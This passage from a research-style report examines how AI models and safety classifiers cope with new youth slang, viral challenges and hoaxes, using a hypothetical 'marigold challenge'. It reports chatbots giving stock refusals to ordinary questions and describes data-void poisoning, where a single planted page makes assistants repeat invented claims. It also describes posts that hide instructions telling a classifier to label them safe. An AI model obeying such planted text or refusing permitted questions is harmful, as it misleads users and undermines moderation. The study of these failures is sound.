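Children may also use words in ways that adults misunderstand, including the adults who label training data. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues recruited 66 young people in China aged 13 to 21. The participants contributed messages that had hurt them and identified other messages in public datasets as toxic. The researchers kept only the 5,092 messages that adults had judged harmless.

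They then tested whether software could tell which messages the young people found toxic. Perspective API was right 44.0% of the time and GPT-4o 61.0%. GPT-4o's score is unimpressive, since a model that called nearly everything toxic scored 56.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points when the researchers added details such as the young person's age and gender and who had sent the message. Training on examples helped another model, GLM-4, which reached 73.2%.

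GPT-4o mostly missed short, indirect remarks, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not", which contains no slang or rude words. Whether it hurts depends on who wrote it and to whom. The participants were more tolerant of friends and family than of strangers, but when they found a relative's message toxic, they tended to rate it as more dangerous. Li and colleagues studied how messages feel to young people, but physical danger doesn't depend on feelings, since a hot toy burns a child whatever she thinks of it. The study is still relevant because it shows that a model can misjudge a message for lack of context even when the message contains only common words.

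#### Youth slang

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested how well people and AI models understand children's online slang. Mehta, who was at a middle school in California, and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions that children use in games and on social media and video sites. They asked 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four AI models to explain the expressions and identify possible harm.

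The children recognised 92% of the safety concerns, the moderators 38% and the parents 35%. The models ranged from 32.5% for Llama 3 to 42.3% for Claude. They scored higher on basic meaning, at 58% to 68%, so they could often explain an expression without recognising how someone might use it to hurt another child. For example, "let him cook" can be sincere praise for a player or a way of mocking him.

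The comparison favours the children because the researchers scored the models' answers against interpretations that young people had approved. The prompt also gave the models only the expression, although its meaning often depends on the conversation. Parents and moderators did poorly too, so an adult who checks a model's work may be no better than the model at spotting what a new phrase means to a 12-year-old.

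*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on young people's chats with AI detected risks in such chats better than existing safety filters. The model's F1 score was 0.88, while the filters' scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, but the model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The risks included emotional dependence and grooming, not new slang or challenges, so the study does not show that such training would help a model recognise a trend whose name it had not seen.

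### How to test this fairly

A high score on an existing safety test does not guarantee that a model can handle new language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared how 20 models ranked on four standard hate speech tests with how they ranked on the two experiments with changing language. The correlations were mostly negative or close to zero. With so few models, the true correlations could be modestly positive, but the standard tests were clearly not a reliable guide to how models ranked in the experiments.

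#### Real trends from after the cutoff

The most realistic test would use challenges that appeared after the model's training data ended. It is hard to confirm that a challenge is that recent, because published cutoffs are inexact and, as Kim and colleagues point out, a word may circulate before its earliest known use. A trend that began several months after the last possible date in the training data is a safer choice, but the newest models can't be tested this way until they have been in use for a while.

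There are also too few such trends. Measuring a success rate near 40% to within five percentage points takes about 370 cases, and nobody has a list of 370 well-documented challenges from the past few months. A few real cases are still worth including to check whether the results from invented cases hold for real ones.

#### Invented names

Testers can make up as many names as they need, as Carpenter and colleagues did, and be sure that no model has seen them used that way. They should include both nonsense words and ordinary words such as "marigold", because a familiar word can mislead a model where a nonsense word would not. KoAGE leaves out old words with new meanings because the new meanings are hard to date, but invented meanings do not have that problem.

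Testers should pair each name with different acts in different versions of the test. Otherwise a model may seem to recognise danger when it is only reacting to a sinister name. They should also vary the context, starting with the name alone, then adding one clue, then a full description. This would show how much context a model needs to give a useful warning, which the opioid study did not establish.

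#### Matched pairs

A model that warns about everything will catch every dangerous challenge, so a test also needs harmless ones. The fairest comparison uses two questions that differ only in the detail that makes one act dangerous. In one version the marigold challenge involves heating the gel toy, and in the other, chilling the toy in the fridge. The model passes only if it warns about the first and helps with the second.

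This makes it hard to score well by giving the same response every time. A model that always warns or never warns gets no pairs right, and one that warns at random half the time would get a quarter of them right. Results for pairs would also show whether a developer had made a model safer or only more likely to warn when a prompt contains the word "challenge".

#### Credit for not knowing

Test results also depend on the format of the answer. *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) criticises tests of new slang for relying on multiple-choice questions and translation, which are unlike the way people use AI. A child asking about a challenge, for example, does not supply four options. The KoAGE results support this criticism, since GPT-5.6 sol chose the right word every time but could define well under half of the new words, even with an example.

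KoAGE counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which makes sense in a vocabulary test. A test on viral challenges should count correct answers, admissions of ignorance and mistakes separately, because a wrong guess can do far more harm than an admission of ignorance. It should also include names that don't refer to any real challenge, for which the best answer is that the model has no information about a challenge by that name.

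### What remains untested on the newest models

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and none used viral challenges. The newest models in the opioid study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the studies of hate speech and youth language mostly used GPT-4o or older models. KoAGE is the most recent study, but it covers Korean vocabulary and does not test whether models can tell if something is dangerous.

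Newer models will probably be better at judging an act, since that draws on general knowledge and reasoning. There is less reason to expect much improvement with names. In KoAGE, a later cutoff helped models with older words, but they still knew few words from the final year before their cutoff. KoAGE also ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting, so they might infer more from a clue with longer to reason.

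All the tests used text, but many children will first see a challenge in a video. A model that can process the video might recognise the act without needing its name. The tests also didn't let the model ask questions. An assistant that has never heard of the marigold challenge can ask the child what it involves, and her answer may be enough for it to judge the danger.

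## Does live web search help, or does it bring in the hoax?

An assistant that has no information about the marigold challenge can also search the web for it. How much this helps depends on what people have published by then. In the first days of a scare, most of what it finds may be warnings from people with no first-hand information.

### From question to answer

Suppose a mother gets a letter from her daughter's school saying the marigold challenge has put children in hospital, and she asks whether the challenge is real.

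The model first writes a search query. A search for "marigold" will return gardening advice, while a search for "marigold challenge hospital" will mostly return pages that repeat the letter's claim, because those pages contain the same words. The model may search several times before it answers.

A search engine ranks pages by how likely each is to satisfy the person searching, which it estimates from signals such as the page's text, links and earlier users' behaviour. For a name that appeared yesterday, there are few links and almost no earlier users. The top results might be a newspaper article, a police notice and a safety company's blog, all based on the same letter. Unless the model traces where each page got its information, it may treat them as independent confirmations.

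Next, the model reads the pages, or often only extracts from them. If an extract describes a dangerous stunt but leaves out the advice against it, a warning can become an instruction, as in the Alexa penny case.

Finally, the model writes its answer. It may cite a page, use a page's content without linking to it, or link to a page without using its content. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that people can see when ordinary search results are an odd mix of blogs and forums with no reputable source, but a fluent paragraph with a few citations hides this.

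### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for searches that turn up little or nothing reliable. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) point out in *Data Voids* that most such searches are rare. They become a problem when many people suddenly make the same one.

Golebiewski and boyd's main example is Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas where a gunman attacked a church in November 2017. Few people had searched for the town before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the attack to Antifa, a left-wing movement, knowing that search engines had little else to show. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to "Far-Right Media". The search page cut the headline off before those words, so it appeared to state the claim as fact. Golebiewski and boyd warn that even headlines denying a rumour can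 help spread it.

The later edition of Golebiewski and boyd's report lists five kinds of data void, including breaking news and newly invented terms. The name of a new viral challenge usually fits both categories. They add that a reporter can set off a rush of searches just by using an unfamiliar phrase.

Search results may contain only warnings even when a challenge is real, because participants tend to post videos inside apps, while schools, police forces and newspapers publish text that search engines can easily find. Such results are therefore weak evidence of whether a challenge is real or a hoax.

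Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages does not solve the problem, because new ones can take their place. They want search companies and publishers to fill the gap in search results with good material. For a hoax challenge, this seems to conflict with the Department for Education's advice not to name the hoax. But a fact check that people find by searching for the name mostly reaches those who have already heard it, so it probably does less harm than naming the hoax in a school assembly.

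### When one page is enough

Guerra and colleagues measured how easily a single page can fill a data void. They invented 56 harmless topics, such as a claim that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone.

The invented material, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers. The figure was 42.3% for the 41 topics whose pages were easier for search engines to find, which implies that the pages for the other 15 rarely or never appeared. A hoax is less likely to reach an answer if its page is hard to find, but typical scares appear on the well-established websites of newspapers and police forces.

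The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the invented material they cited or used, so more than one in five of all answers passed on something false without a warning. Asking a sceptical question helped slightly at best. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect, such as halving the odds of success, but not a small one.

Unlike this test, a real scare produces many pages that repeat each other. Researchers disagree about how much that repetition matters. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) examined why chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The small study found little evidence that Russia had caused this by flooding the web, and suggested that a lack of credible pages could explain it. An article in Lawfare gives repetition more weight, arguing that AI systems reinforce a false story once it has spread across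 enough fringe sites. A hoax challenge could involve both problems, with dozens of pages repeating the story and no reliable source among them.

### Searching for new Chinese slang

Search works better once people have explained a term online. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested search on Chinese words that look harmless but have gained a second, insulting, sexual, criminal or otherwise sensitive meaning. For example, "Android" can describe a person as low-status, in contrast to "Apple".

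The researchers gathered candidate terms from slang websites, earlier datasets and the social network Weibo. A large model, Qwen3-Max, judged each term from its top nine Google results, and human reviewers checked the judgements, leaving 974 terms. The paper calls its approach "consensus-based", meaning consensus among the people who use a word rather than among AI models. A harmful meaning qualified if it appeared on the first page of search results.

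Cui and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pick out a puzzling term, search for it and use the results to judge the whole sentence. They tested it on 490 harmful sentences and 134 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful sentences each version caught, with separate figures for words whose new meaning the original model could and could not explain.

| Version | All words | Known words | Unknown words |
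|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Trained, no search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| Trained, with search | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training. Search added about five percentage points overall, but nearly nine for unknown words and only one for known words. The published scores imply that the version with search wrongly flagged two of the 134 harmless sentences, so it did not succeed by flagging everything.

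Search also improved the explanations. The version without search correctly flagged a phrase that sounds like "mentally ill" in Chinese, but wrongly explained it as a comment on someone's cold personality, which would have misled a moderator who relied on it.

The test may miss challenges in their first days, because the researchers used Google results to choose the words and left out any that a search could not explain. Many of the words they included were not very new, since Gemini 3 Flash, a more recent model, caught 91.8% of the harmful sentences without searching.

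Cui and colleagues describe three kinds of error:

- **Misreading the context.** The model knew that "little fairy" can be an insult, but the playful wording around it led the model to judge the sentence harmless.
- **Applying different rules.** The model worked out that a phrase was code for gay films but judged the sentence acceptable. The researchers counted this as an error because they treat distributing such films as illegal. Other developers might well have a different policy.
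- **Searching for the wrong words.** The model cut a phrase in the wrong place and looked up a meaningless fragment.

The last error was fairly rare. The model's search included the right term about 91% of the time, though it isolated the exact term only 75% of the time.

### Old and new conspiracy theories

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) posed as a casually curious user to compare how chatbots handled old and new conspiracy theories. They asked about five long-debunked theories, including chemtrails and the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and four that were emerging when they collected the data in November 2024. The four emerging theories concerned Hurricane Milton, Haitian immigrants, an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and that month's US election.

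The models tested, which included ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Grok-2 Mini, are now very old, so the results are little guide to how current assistants would score. The differences between the chatbots' approaches are still useful. Perplexity most consistently corrected false claims and pointed to reliable sources. Grok's "Fun Mode" often treated a theory as an open question and recommended websites that promoted it. Gemini gave stock refusals to 36 questions, mostly on politics, and suggested a Google search instead.

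The chatbots did worse on claims that Trump had staged the assassination attempt or rigged the election than on most of the older theories. But they did well on the weeks-old claim that somebody was controlling Hurricane Milton. This may be because a model can reject weather control using general knowledge but needs evidence about the particular event to judge whether a shooting was staged.

FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies wrote safeguards for particular topics, and argue that these can't keep up with new conspiracy theories. They would prefer chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking, whatever the topic. They also doubt that refusing is safe, since a dissatisfied user may ask a less careful chatbot.

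### Tests on false claims in the news

By 2025, most assistants could search the web and had nearly stopped refusing questions about the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Non-answers fell from 31% to zero over the same period, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reposts part of the audit.

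If the remaining answers all debunked the claim, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the changes made chatbots more useful for some questions but also amplified falsehoods. The tools made more errors partly because they answered more often, but the share of false answers among the questions they answered also rose, from 26% to 35%.

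In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each round uses only about ten claims, so some of the change between rounds may come from which ones were chosen.

NewsGuard's scoring can also penalise caution. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports 94 false answers, 38 non-answers and 198 debunks in June 2025. The 40% "fail rate" combines false answers and non-answers, although only 28.5% of responses were false. An assistant that declined to judge a brand-new rumour could therefore count as a failure.

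The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a broader test that used ordinary questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from four assistants. The EBU and BBC found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. According to ASIS International, some answers presented satire as fact. Assistants could make the same mistake with viral challenges, since people make up joke ones.

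#### The 2026 results

The most encouraging result comes from a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The questions concerned 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

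Some answers contained a correction that readers could easily miss. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and attributed it to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

Full Fact (2026) tested an earlier stage of a rumour by asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before it published fact checks on them, and again afterwards. In the five months from February, it found 39 major errors, many about fake or mislabelled images. After the fact checks appeared, every model that had treated a fake photo of a broken aircraft window as real corrected its answer. Other errors persisted, and Grok corrected one claim about New York's mayor but then denied that he was the mayor.

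Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so its results give no error rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer channel rather than the ordinary ChatGPT service, and had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that, when Google retested the same claims on its public website, the answers debunked them.

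Timing may explain part of the difference between the two tests. NewsGuard had already investigated the stories that NPR used, and some were months old, so the chatbots could probably find corrections. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own corrections existed, so its test was closer to the situation of a parent on the day a school letter arrives. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later.

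### Answering the parent

Suppose the school letter describes the marigold challenge as heating a gel-filled toy. The assistant searches and finds two local news articles that quote the letter, a police post that cites the articles, and a safety company's blog that mentions "recent reports". It finds no statement from a hospital and no posts by anyone taking part. The assistant could respond to the mother in three ways.

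| Answer | If children are doing it | If nobody is doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the letter's claims | She learns of the danger, perhaps with some false details | She has more reason to believe a hoax and pass it on |
| Declines to discuss it | She gets no safety advice and may ask a worse source | She still has only the letter to go on |
| Explains the evidence and gives safety advice | She learns of the danger, though the answer may sound less urgent | She learns that the evidence is thin, and the advice is still sound |

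The third answer could read:

> I can't confirm that children are doing this. Several pages warn about a "marigold challenge", but the ones I could trace lead back to your school's letter, which doesn't give a source. I found no hospital reporting an injury and no posts by people taking part, though I can't search every video app. Heating a gel-filled toy is dangerous in any case, because it can burst and cause serious burns. You could ask your daughter what she has seen online lately, without describing the challenge first. If she has been burned, she needs medical help.

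One way to check such an answer is to score it as NPR did, on whether its opening is direct and accurate, whether it examines the claim or its sources, and whether it reaches the right conclusion. Nobody yet knows whether the marigold challenge is real, so an accurate answer would begin by admitting that. An answer that first described injured children and added the doubts six paragraphs later would have the same fault as Meta AI's.

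Asking the daughter an open question is useful whether or not the story is true. If she has heard nothing, her mother has not introduced her to a frightening story or a new dare. If her friends are heating toys, her mother can talk to her directly about burns and tell the school.

If the daughter is the one asking, she may be about to try it, so the assistant should instead start with the risk of burns before discussing how many children are doing it. A story like Momo has no physical stunt to warn about, so the assistant can suggest blocking the messages and talking to the child about what she has seen, and offer a helpline if she is distressed.

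If a hospital confirmed an injury the next day, the assistant would have to revise what it said about the evidence, but the advice about heating the toy could stay the same.

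## How can the rules change without retraining the model?

Web search can give an assistant newer facts about the marigold challenge, but it does not change what the separate safety classifier flags. If that classifier learned its rules from older examples, a developer has to gather new examples and retrain it. With policy-as-prompt, the classifier reads its rules as text, so the developer only has to edit a document.

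### Learned rules and written rules

To build a conventional safety classifier, people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, and a model learns to tell the two groups apart. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, the model is never given the policy and has to infer the rules from the examples. The classifier is quick and cheap to run, but changing its policy requires retraining it.

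If the training examples included many posts about swallowing laundry packets and none about heating toys, the classifier may have learned that detergent is a sign of danger but nothing about heat. Adding heated toys to the written policy would not help, because the classifier has no access to the policy.

New labels take so long to produce that a scare like Momo can peak and fade long before they are ready. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks, so it usually takes several months to get a few thousand good labels.

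With policy-as-prompt, the developer puts the policy and the content to be checked in a general language model's prompt. The model's training already covers what heat does to a sealed toy, so the policy only has to state what is allowed. The developer doesn't need to collect examples first, though a few help.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Anyone can download and run the models. The developer supplies a policy and something to classify, which can be a user's message, an assistant's answer or a whole chat. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies. It handles only text, so a video would need a transcript or description.

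The developer decides how the system handles flagged content. It might remove a flagged post or send it to a moderator, and it might respond to a flagged question with a safety warning instead of the usual answer. If the system just ended the conversation, a child who asked how long to heat a toy wouldn't be warned that the toy could burst.

OpenAI recommends the models when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when a developer has too few examples to train one, or when good explanations matter more than speed. A new viral challenge fits this description well, except that a child talking to an assistant expects a quick answer.

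The models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI can change the tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, this kind of checking has used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

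#### What the scores measure

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label each text under all of them. It also reports a public test, ToxicChat, which uses questions that people asked a chatbot.

| Model | Every label correct (%) | ToxicChat F1 (%) |
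|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (no safeguard training) | 32.5 | 76.7 |

The larger safeguard model could still get most decisions right despite scoring 46.3%, because the internal test counts a text as correct only if the model's labels match the experts' under every policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used.

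The extra training raised the larger model's score by nearly 14 percentage points. Both models also beat gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI calls surprising given their small size, but the smaller one did so by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI gives no margin of error for that comparison. On ToxicChat, gpt-5-thinking scored slightly higher than both.

### Newer models and harder tests

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify exactly which rules a conversation broke. The researchers, from TikTok's owner ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used AI models to write 1,000 chatbot conversations and three policies for each. The easiest policies had about 16 separate rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, which brought the average to 29 rules. The hardest policies expressed similar rules using made-up concepts that could not have appeared in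 any model's training data.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | Made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

This measure is also strict, because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time would get a perfect list in only about 52% of cases. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably quite reliable on single rules. But gpt-oss-safeguard almost never produced a perfect list once rules had exceptions. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time, partly because they had already picked out the relevant context for it.

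A developer adding a rule about a new challenge should therefore keep it short and check it separately. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 English words) and warns that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

On the easiest level, a common mistake was matching keywords without checking who was saying what. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot had endorsed a claim when it had only quoted or denied it. That would be a serious fault in a filter for viral challenges, because warnings and news reports use the same words as dares.

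Models can also stick to what they learned in training when a rule changes. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, warns that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The researchers trained their model on the same content under different rules, so that a text could be safe under one policy and unsafe under another. In tests with changing rules, their model averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

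A model can catch most violations and still flag many harmless items. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested models on policies written by users. In one test, GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of the violations, but about 31% of the items it flagged were harmless. The researchers' much smaller model caught 82.2% and was more accurate overall, though GPT-5.2 beat it on a second test.

gpt-oss-safeguard still performs fairly well against a different system that is also called AdaGuard. In an October comparison, *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an overall F1 score of 90.3 for its system, which was built from much smaller models, and 90.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Cheaper models can now do nearly the same job, which matters to a platform that has to check millions of posts. None of these comparisons included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

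### OpenAI's rule on dangerous challenges

Someone has to write the rules, even for a model that follows them perfectly. In March 2026, after changing its own products for teenagers, OpenAI published ready-made policies for apps that teenagers use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects, including "Dangerous activities and challenges", graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on what to cover and on borderline cases.

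According to OpenAI, even experienced teams struggle to turn a broad safety goal into a precise rule, which can leave gaps in protection or lead to filters that block too much. The company calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt them.

OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* stores each policy as a text file containing labels and examples. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy text and the content to check, and decides what each label should trigger, such as filtering or human review. Each policy also has a validation set of test cases, which OpenAI tells developers to run before they use an edited policy.

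That last step guards against side effects. If a developer added a sentence about heating toys and the model began to flag recipes, a test case about cooking would reveal the problem before it reached users. But a validation set from March cannot show whether the model handles a trend that began in November, so the developer has to add new cases along with the new sentence. Somebody also has to notice the trend. An app that copied the policy in March will keep that version until its developer edits it.

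### Naming a trend or describing the harm

OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, which calls for industry-wide protections, gives Tide Pods (a brand of laundry packet) and Benadryl as examples of dangerous challenges. Both examples are well documented and quickly show readers what kind of behaviour the Blueprint covers. But they date from 2018 and 2020, and a filter that looked only for those names would miss a child heating a NeeDoh toy.

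A rule can instead describe how the harm happens. "Encouraging someone to misuse a medicine or swallow a household product" covers both of the Blueprint's examples and would still apply if teenagers switched products or renamed the dare. It also doesn't depend on how many people are taking part, so it stays correct if a reported trend turns out to be a hoax.

However, such a rule relies on the model to connect a post with the harm. If the post gives only a new name, the model may not be able to make that connection. A list of current names can help, provided the name alone does not decide the label. A description of physical harm also doesn't cover a story like Momo, which involves no particular stunt. A policy would need a separate rule on threatening or frightening messages, with an exception for people who are debunking the story or asking for help.

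Descriptions can be too broad as well. "Heating a sealed object filled with gel" would cover the toys, but also the reusable heat packs people warm up for a sore back.

### A rule for the marigold challenge

Suppose, as before, that the marigold challenge involves heating a gel-filled toy. OpenAI's guide recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It advises against vague words such as "usually" and suggests sending unclear cases to a person. A short rule could read:

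> **Instructions:** Answer 1 if the content breaks this rule, 0 if it does not, and R if a person should review it.
>
> **Definition:** A sealed toy has gel or liquid inside and no opening. Products made for heating, such as heat packs, do not count.
>
> **Breaks the rule (1):** Content that encourages, dares or helps someone to heat a sealed toy, or claims that doing so is safe.
>
> **Does not break the rule (0):** Content that warns about heating a sealed toy, reports that someone did it, asks whether it is dangerous, asks for first aid, or jokes about it without encouraging anyone.
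>
> **Review (R):** Content that invites people to join a challenge, or asks how to do one, without making clear what the challenge involves.
>
> **Names in use:** "Marigold challenge" (added 20 November 2026). Gardeners also use this name for a contest, so the name alone does not decide the label.

The finished version would also need four to six borderline examples, which would fit within the recommended length. The next table shows the results of applying the rule by hand to four invented texts, compared with a cruder rule that flags any mention of the marigold challenge.

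| Text | Rule above | Name-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction:** "Heat your gel toy, film what happens and tag three friends." | 1 | 0 |
| **News report:** "A boy burned his hands after heating a gel toy for the marigold challenge, his mother said." | 0 | 1 |
| **Parent's question:** "Is the marigold challenge dangerous? My daughter's friends are heating gel toys." | 0 | 1 |
| **Joke:** "Marigold challenge at mine tonight, bring oven gloves." | R | 1 |

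The name-only rule misses the one text that tells people to do the dare, but it flags the report and the worried parent's message. Real dares will often include the name, so the rule would usually perform better than it does here, but it would still block many of the people asking for help.

The joke is the hardest case. It might be a harmless remark between adults or a real invitation, and the text does not mention a toy. A moderator on a public platform could take time to check who posted it and what came before. An assistant has to respond during the conversation, so it should ask what the challenge involves, whatever label the classifier gives.

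The developer also needs to choose which text to check. In the Alexa penny case, the web page warned against the stunt, so a rule like this one would have allowed it. But Alexa read aloud only the description of the stunt, which would have broken the rule. A classifier can catch this mistake only if it checks the assistant's answer.

A correct result by hand does not guarantee that a model will give the same labels. The developer would have to test the model on many more texts, including ones about heat packs and gardening contests, and news reports that quote a dare word for word. These texts should differ from the examples in the policy, or the model could copy the answers.

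### Updating decided cases

Some distinctions are easier to show with examples than to write down as rules. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that judges new posts by comparing them with old ones. Staff change the system's behaviour by editing a library of decided cases, without retraining its models.

CaseLaw uses a model called NoteCap to turn a post's text, images, video and sound into a structured summary that keeps the most suspicious phrases word for word. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as one vote for its label if the new post meets that threshold. The system applies the label with the most votes, or sends the post to a human reviewer if no case is close enough.

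Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. The researchers kept 5,000 for the test and used the rest for training and tuning. They then introduced exemptions that changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. The table shows average precision and recall across the four levels, before and after the change. Class-RAG is an earlier system that combines a trained classifier with retrieved examples.

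| System | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |

CaseLaw lost almost no accuracy, while the others lost more than ten points. But Lu and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels. If they did not, its drop mostly shows the effect of changing a policy without updating the classifier, and a retrained model might have done much better.

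CaseLaw avoids retraining but still requires labelling. If the changed labels were spread evenly across its library of 40,000 cases, about 8,000 cases needed a new label. In the experiment, moderators had already supplied both sets of labels. A company facing a sudden change would have to produce the new labels itself or find a reliable way to select the cases that need relabelling.

A new challenge might require far fewer cases. At first no case in the library would closely match a post about heating toys, so the post should go to a person. Once moderators had decided several such posts and added them to the library, those cases would vote on similar posts. If five old cases about harmless toys also qualified to vote, moderators would need six new ones to outvote them. Lu and colleagues warn against filling the library with near-copies, though, because one wrong decision could then win every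 vote.

The fixed models can still misinterpret something new. If NoteCap described a marigold post as gardening, the system would compare it with gardening posts and might find them all similar enough to label it "safe", so nobody would review it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how accurate, complete and recent the library is.

CaseLaw has an advantage in consistency. When the researchers used NoteCap to summarize the same posts five times, the five closest cases never changed. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries, they changed for 11.6% of safe posts. A model that reasons from a written policy can also give different answers to the same question, which is hard to explain to someone whose post was removed one day but not the next.

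### Objections to policy-as-prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written rule influences a model but cannot guarantee what it does. When a developer adds a policy to a commercial model, the instructions of the company that made the model take priority if the two conflict, so the model may not follow the policy.

This objection is weaker for a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, because the developer can run it independently and write its highest-priority instructions. But people can also hide instructions in the content being classified. For example, a post might include a sentence telling the classifier to label it safe. In a chat test of a similar trick, OpenAI found that the larger safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI did not run this test on classification, so the rates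 there may differ.

Neumann and colleagues also question how quick the method is. Editing a sentence takes a minute, but experts still have to agree on the wording and test it. Neumann and colleagues want moderators to stay involved, partly because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision and users need a way to appeal. Communities that write their own rules may also lose expertise if volunteers stop applying the rules or start rewording them to suit the model. The paper relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it does not show how often these problems occur.

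A model's explanation may not be enough to settle an appeal. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content or language that does not match the policy it was given. A moderator reviewing a decision should check the post against the rule itself.

#### Where trained classifiers do better

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. The safeguard models are also too slow and expensive to run on all content, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to find content on sensitive subjects. Safety Reasoner then examines that content more carefully.

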